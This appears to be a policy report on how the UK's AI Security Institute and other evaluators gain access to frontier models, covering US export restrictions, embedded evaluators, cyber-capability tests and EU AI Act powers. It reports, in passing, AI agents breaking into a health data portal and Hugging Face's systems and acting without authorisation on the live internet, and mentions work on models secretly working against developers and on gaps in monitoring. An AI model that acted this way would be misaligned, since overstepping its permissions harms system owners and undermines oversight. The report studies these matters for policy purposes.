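On 16 June, four days into the block, a British minister told the House of Lords that the government had used findings from AISI's earlier tests to advise companies and regulators on their defences. According to Westminster Brief, the minister was asked whether Britain had sought an assurance that the US would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the weakness. The minister said only that the two governments were in touch, and declined to discuss American export decisions.

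AISI could not have continued its tests during the block without a licence or an exemption, because US export rules treat foreign government agencies as foreign persons. There is no public evidence that AISI was among Lutnick's trusted partners. Anthropic said the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure.

AISI had the model again within a month of the block's end. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that on 28 July AISI was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in versions that neither company sold to the public. The block therefore seems to have done little practical damage in June. If the letter had come a few weeks earlier, while AISI was still testing the two models, it could have stopped the work partway through.

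#### Whether the order was lawful

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. But in May 2025 the same administration had announced that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule that would have controlled the export of advanced models' weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

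Mayer Brown's lawyers raise three doubts about the order:

- Export law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. Lutnick did not identify what Mythos and Fable were necessary for.
- Customers used the models remotely, without receiving the weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none.
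- One of the two provisions that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but his order covered every foreigner in the world.

The second doubt matters most to foreign institutes, which can usually run their tests remotely. If the department's older opinions are right, export controls do not cover most of that testing.

A court may never settle the point. One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but the department lifted the controls by the end of the month. In any case, a developer facing criminal penalties will probably comply with an order before contesting it. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and a misunderstanding, but still switched the models off that evening.

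### How AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1

The events of the autumn are harder to establish, because officials described many of them anonymously. The table gives the basis for each.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1, and AISI has not tested it | Anthropic's announcement, and a letter from AISI's director |
| First week of September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra after AISI has tested it | Statements by the Cabinet Office and AISI |
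| September, exact date unclear | Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, tells a parliamentary committee's chair that no organisation outside the United States has Mythos 5.1 | His letter, as quoted in the press |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until a US review | Two unnamed people, one of them a senior US official; a British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
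| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that Washington has dropped the request | A newspaper report, without public confirmation from the US government |
| 12 October | Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, says AISI is testing the latest models | A public speech |
| 1 December | AISI publishes test results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI's own publication |

De Zoete's letter went to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne had written to him on 7 September. In that letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), he complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, which the committee wanted for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. He did not mention Mythos 5.1, so either he raised the model separately or de Zoete brought it up himself. Parliament had no routine way of learning that AISI had lost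 access to a model.

The September request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's two sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. Their accounts are reasonable evidence that officials made the request, especially with the British confirmation, but weaker evidence for the details, since nobody has published the request or said when officials made it.

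It is unclear which models the request covered. ITPro linked it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. ITPro concluded that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Other accounts of the Politico story refer only to "new models", and neither company has confirmed that it withheld any of these three.

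#### Whether the request explains the missing model

Some reports treat the request as the cause of AISI's exclusion. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that the American request led Anthropic to keep Mythos 5.1 from British officials. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. A request made after 1 September could not have caused a decision that Anthropic had already carried out by that date.

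Anthropic's own announcement is better evidence that the US government played some part. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic added that it was working with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. A company that had excluded foreign partners for purely commercial reasons would have had little need to coordinate with the government before admitting them. But the statement doesn't show that officials had forbidden a British test, and Anthropic has not explained its decision.

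The senior US official told Politico that reviewing new frontier models at home first "has been our policy". Bloomberg's report, carried in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, calls the request a "change of US policy". The record before September supports Bloomberg's description. Anthropic said in June that the US government and AISI had both tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, and did not mention any rule that the US government had to finish first.

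AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which may be consistent with a policy of US review first. American officials could have finished their own tests before AISI began, or OpenAI might not yet have received a request to let them go first. No public source gives the order of the two governments' tests.

The most plausible explanation is that, after the June block, Anthropic let American officials influence who received its most capable model, and that the September request extended this approach to OpenAI. This is a guess, and Anthropic may have made the decision on its own. If the guess is wrong, the October reversal removed an obstacle that had little to do with Mythos 5.1.

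### The arguments on each side

The American official gave two reasons. One was that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. This argument is serious when a model can find unknown flaws in software, because anyone who has the model can find weaknesses in American networks that officials would like to repair first. The incidents of that summer made the concern more urgent. The day before Politico's report, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June.

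But British networks run much of the same software, so a delay that gives the United States time to repair its systems leaves Britain less time to repair its own before attackers get similar tools. A delay of two weeks might be justified, but three months would be hard to justify, and the official did not mention a limit. AISI's July test, in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet, could have given US officials another reason for caution, but they do not seem to have cited it publicly.

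The other reason was that the developers are "American companies". This is a claim to control the technology, and it would apply equally to a harmless model. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected this kind of claim. He argued, TNW reports, that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. American officials may therefore regard a British-led group of institutes asking for early access as an attempt to govern US technology from abroad. McBride called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

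TNW also reports an American lawyer's suggestion that Britain was being punished for regulating online speech. The evidence for this is poor. According to de Zoete, no organisation in any other foreign country had Mythos 5.1 either, and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received only the previous model.

British ministers avoided criticising Washington in public, which made sense because they needed its help. Their spokesman said that AISI was still working closely with the US government and the companies, and that "these risks do not stop at national borders". Officials played down the effect of the request, but the Financial Times reported that they privately feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was also in New York that week to promote Britain as an "honest broker" on AI rules, while Donald Trump was dismissing global regulation as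 a "globalist scheme".

A stronger British argument would have been that AISI is useful to the United States. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more capacity than CAISI. The two institutes also published a joint evaluation in July, which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was behind the leading closed American models in hacking. If Washington keeps AISI away from new American models, it gives up a second opinion from a larger team.

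In September, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, enikos.gr's Greek account of the Politico story, describes the developers' choice between withholding their models from one of the best-funded government testers in the world and risking the White House's displeasure.

In June, OpenAI described the limited release of GPT-5.6 as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. Also in June, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An unpublished request to withhold models from an ally would not meet that standard, but neither company is known to have refused it.

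### What the October reversal secured

According to the Telegraph, American developers could now give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Reuters interpreted this as a softer approach to international work on AI safety in a story carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

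Narayan had lobbied for the change. In his speech the next day, he attributed it to a recent summit that brought together King Charles III, ministers and technology executives. NDTV Profit quotes him as saying that Britain had worked with Washington "to retain access". "Retain" suggests that AISI had never lost access, so the British government could announce a success without first acknowledging a setback. The Indian Express notes that ministers have never confirmed any loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1.

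On the available evidence, the reversal removed a US objection without giving AISI a right to test models. Neither government has published a text describing which models AISI may test, how early, or in what circumstances the United States could object again. The Commerce Department has not publicly promised to exempt AISI from future export controls. The reversal also does not oblige developers to share anything, so Anthropic could withhold its next model for reasons of its own.

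The evidence that testing continued is also inconclusive. The only model Narayan named was Google's, but Politico's report was about OpenAI and Anthropic, so AISI might have received Google's model even if the US government had not changed its position.

AISI's December publication is better evidence, because it concerns one of the two companies that had received the request. According to an AFP report in The Jakarta Post, AISI tested OpenAI's models without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping hackers, and gave them a simulated company network to attack. AISI had spent five months building and securing the test. The first time AISI used it, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. An ordinary customer could not have run this test, so OpenAI was evidently still cooperating with AISI on sensitive work.

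The AFP report doesn't say whether AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. There is no comparable evidence for Anthropic. AISI's list of publications in late November included no evaluation of Mythos 5.1, but AISI doesn't disclose everything it receives and may have tested the model without publishing the results.

TNW suggested in September that the exclusion would look like an exception if Anthropic's next frontier model reached AISI early. By that measure, the outcome was still uncertain in December. Even so, the reversal suggests that McBride was too pessimistic about the short term, because a British minister changed American policy in less than three weeks. But the minister did so by personal lobbying, and a Kenyan or Korean minister would have been much less likely to succeed.

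### Signs of a restriction, and precautions

An institute will seldom receive formal notice that a foreign government has intervened. The June letter became public because Anthropic had to switch off a popular product. A private request about a single tester causes no such disruption, so AISI might have to infer it from smaller signs.

- The developer's announcement may limit a model to organisations in its own country, or mention that it is coordinating access with its government. Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1 did both, more than three weeks before Politico reported the request.
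- Staff who used to arrange access may refer the institute to their lawyers, or ask for the testers' nationalities. Questions about nationality are a particular warning of export controls.
- A launch at home may suddenly become smaller. The government's request about GPT-5.6 limited American customers too, which showed that officials were already taking an interest in who received new models.
- Other foreign testers may lose access at the same time. If only one institute does, the cause is more likely to be a dispute with that institute. If rival developers all exclude foreigners in the same week, their government is the more likely cause.

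A government may restrict foreign testing even when its own institute has good relations with the foreign one. AISI and CAISI had worked together on Kimi K3 two months before the request, which came from a different part of the US government.

The simplest precaution is to ask each developer to promise to tell the institute, as far as the law allows, if a government has asked or ordered it to withhold a model. The developer should also say which it was. Ministers would then know whether to negotiate with the company, appeal to its government or apply for a licence. A notice clause in a voluntary memorandum would not be legally binding, but a company that had signed it would find it harder to justify not telling the institute.

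Governments can also negotiate before a crisis. Britain could seek a standing exemption for AISI from any future export controls on models. Lutnick exempted some partners two weeks after his first letter, so the department can make exceptions. If Washington insists on testing first, Britain could ask for a deadline after which the developer may share the model, perhaps the 30 days set in the June executive order. For classified results, Britain would need a channel between people with security clearances on both sides.

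An office in the United States, like the one AISI announced in San Francisco in 2024, would help less, because the June order also covered foreigners inside the country. Working with several developers protects an institute if one of them refuses, as happened with Google's model in October, but not if the US government restricts testing and all of the developers are American.

An institute should run its most important tests in the first days of access and send ministers provisional findings before the full report is ready, because governments can still use the results if access ends. In June the British government could keep using AISI's results for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after Anthropic switched the models off.

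AISI should also prepare to test a model on the day it goes on public sale, in case it doesn't get early access. This would have only partly replaced early access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered that model only to approved partners. AISI could have bought access only to Fable 5.1, with its safeguards still on.

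## What can be tested without special access

An institute without early access can test models after launch, run open-weight models on its own computers, hire outside evaluators, or study what developers publish. Each method leaves something out, usually the strongest models or the versions without safeguards.

| Method | What an institute can learn | What it misses | When the answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
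| Testing a released model through the public interface | What customers can get the model to do, and how well its safeguards hold | What the model could do without safeguards, and any model sold only to approved partners | Days or weeks after launch |
| Running an open-weight model | What the model can do, even with its safeguards removed | The strongest closed models | After the weights come out, which for hacking means months after closed models reached the same level |
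| Hiring outside evaluators | Results in subjects where the institute has no specialists | Whatever the developer keeps from the evaluators | Before launch only if the developer lets the evaluators in early |
| Reading the developer's evidence | The developer's own tests and reasoning, sometimes including models it uses internally | Evidence that the developer keeps private | Often on launch day, though a careful review takes longer |

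### Models already on sale

In July 2026 the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, one week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the model. The assessment describes two tests. In ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks, models try to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks. In "The Last Ones", they attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5.

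An institute with only customer accounts could not have made this comparison properly. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed US models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The US models would probably have refused many of the tasks through the public interfaces, so Kimi K3 might have looked like the better hacker. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements restricted the institutes to a few tests, so they based their estimate of its overall hacking skill on ExploitBench alone.

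Tests through the public interface are more useful for finding out what customers can get from a model. Developers change safeguards up to and after launch, so an institute that repeats the same test every month could notice when an update has weakened them.

The developer receives every prompt, however, so an institute that sends its private tasks risks giving them away. The developer can also close the institute's account. Masakhane, an African research community, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in six African languages through the companies' online services, partly on free credits from OpenAI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out that the team would have had to stop if it had lost access. None of the credit programmes the paper examined offered long-term access with automatic renewal. A government can avoid applying for credits by paying the normal price, but it still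 has to follow the developer's terms of use.

### Open-weight models and the gap behind closed ones

An institute testing an open-weight model can keep its tasks private, and the developer can't change or withdraw the institute's copy. But the best closed models are ahead of open-weight ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tries to measure the gap.

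AISI gave two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest 18 tasks were for technical people without much security knowledge, and the hardest eight were for experts with at least ten years' experience. AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones. It then looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between the release dates.

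On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The published gap of four to seven months comes from these two results. In 2025, AISI's internal tests had shown a gap of six to ten months.

The range describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models at hacking. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

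AISI tested only hacking and warns readers not to draw conclusions about other capabilities. The warning is well founded, since the gap for GLM-5.2 varied by almost three months between two kinds of hacking test. It could vary much more in biology, where a developer may have removed dangerous material from the training data. The gap can also differ between capability and safety. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an outside evaluation that put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading US models in capability but far behind them in safety.

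#### What this says about closed models

Suppose Korea's institute finds that an open-weight model can break into a simulated network. The institute can reasonably assume that the leading closed models have been able to do the same for some months, and it can warn Korean companies without asking any developer for access. If the open model fails, the institute learns almost nothing about the closed ones.

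The gap also helps with planning. If it stays the same, hackers will be able to download something like today's best closed model within about half a year, without its safeguards. But AISI's figure measures time, and the difference in skill over four months depends on how much models improved in those months. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will match them. Kimi K3 partly matched them, completing The Last Ones once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two best closed models.

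An institute's tests of an open-weight model can't show whether a particular closed model obeys its instructions or how good that model's safeguards are. They also reveal little about unreleased models that developers use internally, which may be much more capable than anything on sale.

### Outside evaluators

Institutes can also hire private evaluators. In early 2025 the US institute chose Scale AI, a company that tests models, as its first independent evaluator. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the two would design tests together, and developers could have their models tested at Scale and decide whether to share the results with the institutes. Scale argued that governments would otherwise need their own costly testing facilities, which is plausible, though Scale has a commercial interest in saying so. The arrangement reduces the number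 of staff the government needs but not its dependence on developers. If an institute instead paid an evaluator to test a released model, it could insist on receiving the results.

METR states in *Featured Research* that it takes no compensation for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. It therefore depends on developers for access, much as AISI does.

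#### The embedded evaluators

By mid-November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both appointed evaluators to work inside the companies, following promises Amodei and Altman made in September. The table draws on Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and press reports, mainly Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

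| Company | Evaluator | Work and known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assesses risks. Six staff have office space, company hardware and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture | Will test models and their behaviour. At an early stage, and Anthropic pays for the work |
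| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Examines whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Assesses alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) |
| OpenAI | Transluce, a research group | Looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
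| OpenAI | Goodfire, which studies models' internals | Analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish its findings |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the most generous of those known. Reuters reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover. METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. A government that hired METR for a different job therefore couldn't count on learning what the embedded team had found.

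Accenture is a more questionable choice. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's requirement that evaluators not depend on it financially. A group of evaluators has also argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

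OpenAI's terms are stricter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

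The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme doesn't give them the employee-like access Altman pledged. The published terms seem to support this, since Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

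There appears to be no public evidence that either company shares the results with any government, including the US government, before publication. AISI can read METR's reports when the public does, with the same redactions. An institute negotiating a memorandum with Anthropic could ask for the unredacted versions, which would take less of the company's staff time than a new round of tests.

### Reading the developer's evidence

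A developer's reports can cover things that outside tests would miss, such as how much its models speed up its own research. But readers have to take much of the evidence on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of the results. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company. For a 2025 review, METR also received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees.

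A foreign institute with only the public report can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence Anthropic describes. It can compare each report with the previous one and ask why a test or a warning has disappeared. It can also send the company written questions, as METR did. Anthropic does not have to answer, but if it refused, ministers would know which claims they should not rely on.

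The institute could also wait for someone else's review. METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day the model came out. It published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, by which time the company had launched newer models.

Even with complete evidence, it is "very difficult" to be sure a result means much outside the conditions of the test, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety research group, told NPR. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes similar doubts among other researchers and AI companies.

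### Taking part in a test and controlling one

Many institutes gain experience by joining tests that other institutes run. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, published in November 2026, examines how much control they also gain. Its framework covers power (who controls an evaluation), access (the terms on which others may use the resources), adequacy (whether those resources are good enough) and independence (whether the evaluators could choose, run, publish and continue the work without anyone's approval).

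The study divides power into two parts. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, money and access to models. The combinations give four arrangements:

- In "extractive collaboration", a participant has neither kind of authority, or only a share of the design, and supplies data or tasks for someone else's evaluation.
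- In "dependent innovation", a team designs its own evaluation but relies on resources that others can withdraw.
- In "constrained independence", a team designs and runs its own evaluation but lacks the money to expand or continue it.
- In "execution without design", a participant runs tests that others designed, as the European AI Office did in the Network's third exercise.

#### The evidence from Africa

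The researchers assessed 47 sources in detail and selected 12 African evaluation projects dating from November 2022 to December 2025. Three researchers classified each project independently and then settled their disagreements. They labelled four projects as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence.

Only two projects achieved high independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition with a foundation grant, and a group of South African universities classified the sentiment of tweets in five languages on their own computers and paid cloud services. Both teams controlled their own resources, while teams that controlled only the design reached partial independence at most. The researchers concede that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

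None of the projects documented access to an unreleased model. Money and hardware were not always the main obstacle. A Spanish team needed only one consumer graphics card for its work with ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. The hospitals collected the images but had no recorded part in the design or analysis.

#### The 29 records

The researchers also recorded what each of the ten members did in the Network's three joint exercises, to see whether African poverty explained the pattern. This gave 29 records, because the United States was absent from the third exercise. Seven of the records show no role, because the report on the first exercise names only its three leaders.

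| Member | First exercise, 2024 | Second exercise, 2025 | Third exercise, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Joint leader, ran models | Led, ran models | Led one strand, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Joint leader, ran models | Led one strand, ran models | Led one strand, ran models |
| United States | Joint leader, ran models | Helped with the hacking analysis | Absent |
| Japan | No recorded role | Helped to lead, ran models | Translated tasks, checked answers |
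| Australia | No recorded role | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | No recorded role | Supplied a hacking test, checked answers | Wrote new tasks, ran models |
| Korea | No recorded role | Translated tests, checked answers | Ran models |
| European AI Office | No recorded role | Joined discussions | Ran models |
| Canada | No recorded role | Translated tasks, checked answers | Translated tasks, checked answers |
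| Kenya | No recorded role | Checked answers | Wrote new tasks, checked answers |

The leaders also ran the models. Canada is rich but has no recorded runs, so income can't fully explain which countries ran them. Kenya is the clearest example of a country taking part without controlling the test. Its researchers wrote new tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform, with its own scoring rules. Kenya had no documented right to rerun the test if it disagreed with a score.

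In the third exercise, the automatic scorers disagreed with human reviewers between 15% and 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The study links this to the weak position of the people who speak these languages, though it acknowledges that it can't show cause. The second exercise fits this explanation less well, because the greatest disagreement, almost 19%, was in Japanese, and Japan was one of the leaders.

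The researchers worked from public documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's, so a role missing from the documents may only be unreported. They also can't tell whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models, which makes "extractive" a harsh word for what could have been an agreed division of work. Two of the joint exercises are also among the 12 African projects, so the two sets of evidence overlap.

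*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* recommends giving every participant direct access to the models and computing power, and letting each lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring. Participants should also be free to publish separately and keep using the tools they helped build. The Network could do most of this for open-weight models without asking a developer, but Kenya would still need computers to run the models and a partner willing to divide the work differently.

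### What an institute needs of its own

No public source appears to set a minimum size for an evaluation institute, but the published costs suggest that one could be fairly small. AISI estimated that one full run of The Last Ones costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Running a large open-weight model privately costs more because it needs several high-end processors, but an institute can rent them for the few weeks of a test. Sunbird's whole study used about 20 hours of processor time.

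Staff are a bigger expense. METR and Apollo each assigned six people to their embedded teams, while METR and Redwood needed only two people and three weeks to find new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. A reasonable guess at the minimum is six to eight people, including software engineers, a hacking specialist, someone who understands statistics, and someone responsible for security. The security role is necessary. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

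The institute would also need its own test sets. If a model solves half of 40 independent tasks, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. With 100 tasks, it falls to about 10. AISI's full set of short hacking tasks has 96. A small institute could start with 40 and add more each year, reserving some for open-weight models on its own machines so that no developer sees them. Building a realistic simulated network is much harder, as AISI's five months of work on its newest one suggests.

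A team of this size should cost far less than CAISI's regular $10 million a year, let alone AISI's much larger budget. Private evaluators can have much more money; METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, nearly as much as AISI spends in a year. But those were donations made over a short period, and an institute needs steady funding to test each new generation of models. The study of African projects found that all 12 relied on temporary resources. It classifies Kenya's team as a permanent institute with a multi-year mandate, but found no public record that the team has its own computing power.

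An institute with so few people should probably leave the simulated networks to AISI and begin with languages and frauds that larger institutes know little about. Kenya already has ten tasks of this kind, and could start by running them itself and having Kiswahili speakers check every score.

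## What existing laws can compel

A small institute could do more if the law required developers to help it. By December 2026, the European Union, South Korea and some US states had laws on the most advanced models, but most only required companies to describe their own safety work. The EU's AI Act goes furthest by letting a public body demand access to the model itself, though the EU does not appear to have used that power yet.

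### Six duties, from publication to approval

The table lists the duties a law could impose, starting with the least demanding.

| Duty | What the developer has to do | What a government learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | State which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous | What the company has promised |
| Report incidents | Tell an authority when a model causes serious harm or escapes control | Where the promises failed, if the company noticed |
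| Answer information requests | Supply the documents and explanations that an authority asks for | Facts the company would not have volunteered, such as poor test results |
| Submit to an audit | Let an independent outsider check its records and practices | Whether the company's account is accurate |
| Give a public body access to the model | Let officials or their experts run their own tests | What the model can do, including things the company never tested |
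| Obtain approval before release | Keep the model off the market until an authority agrees | Nothing extra, but the authority can refuse a launch until it has its answers |

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and each duty would have helped a government differently. Officials could have learned from a published framework how OpenAI meant to contain its agents, and from an incident report that the containment had failed. With a power to request information, they could have asked how often this had happened before. An auditor could have checked the answer against OpenAI's logs. Officials with access to the models could have tried to reproduce the behaviour and tested whether a new safeguard stopped it. A rule requiring approval before release would probably not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during a test.

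The AI Act provides for official access to models but has no general requirement for an annual audit of their developers, even though an audit is the less demanding duty.

### Which models the EU's AI Act covers

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. A foreign developer must usually appoint a representative in the EU before offering the model there.

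The duties most useful to an evaluation institute apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning those with abilities advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

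A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model is not among the most advanced. If the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold. The Commission can therefore learn of a model that is still in training, whereas AISI depends on developers to tell it.

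A company places a model on the market by making it available in the EU for the first time, whether through an online service, a download or another product. The Commission also counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as running it in a process that is essential to a service for customers. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some documentation requirements, unless the model has systemic risk. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

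### What developers must test and document

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model (the company that places it on the market) to publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. The provider must also keep technical documents that include its evaluation results, and give them to the AI Office on request. Open-weight models without systemic risk are exempt from this last duty.

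For models with systemic risk, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the law, sets out four more duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce risks to the EU from the model's development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on from attack.

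The company does all of this testing itself. The AI Office sees the results, but it must keep trade secrets confidential, so it could not simply forward a developer's documents to Canada or Japan.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these broad duties into specific steps. It is voluntary, and a company that hasn't signed it can use other adequate means to show the Commission that it meets the duties. Signatories of the safety chapter commit to assessing a model's risks fully before placing it on the market and to sending the AI Office a report on the model, normally by launch. They also commit to bringing in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

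Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has described testing by external experts as an obligation under the Act, which goes a little further than the text. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but doesn't say that outsiders must do it. That expectation comes from the Code. A company that rejected the Code could argue that testing by its own staff was enough, although the Commission might not accept this.

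### How the Commission can obtain a model

If the AI Office suspects that a model is better at hacking than its developer admits, the Act and its implementing rules provide for the following steps.

1. The Commission asks for documents or other information. The European Commission's *Article 91* page specifies that the request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
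2. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its scientific panel. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it must consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, beforehand.
3. The Commission decides what access it needs and by when.
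4. The AI Office, or independent experts whom the Commission appoints, test the model.
5. If the evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary.

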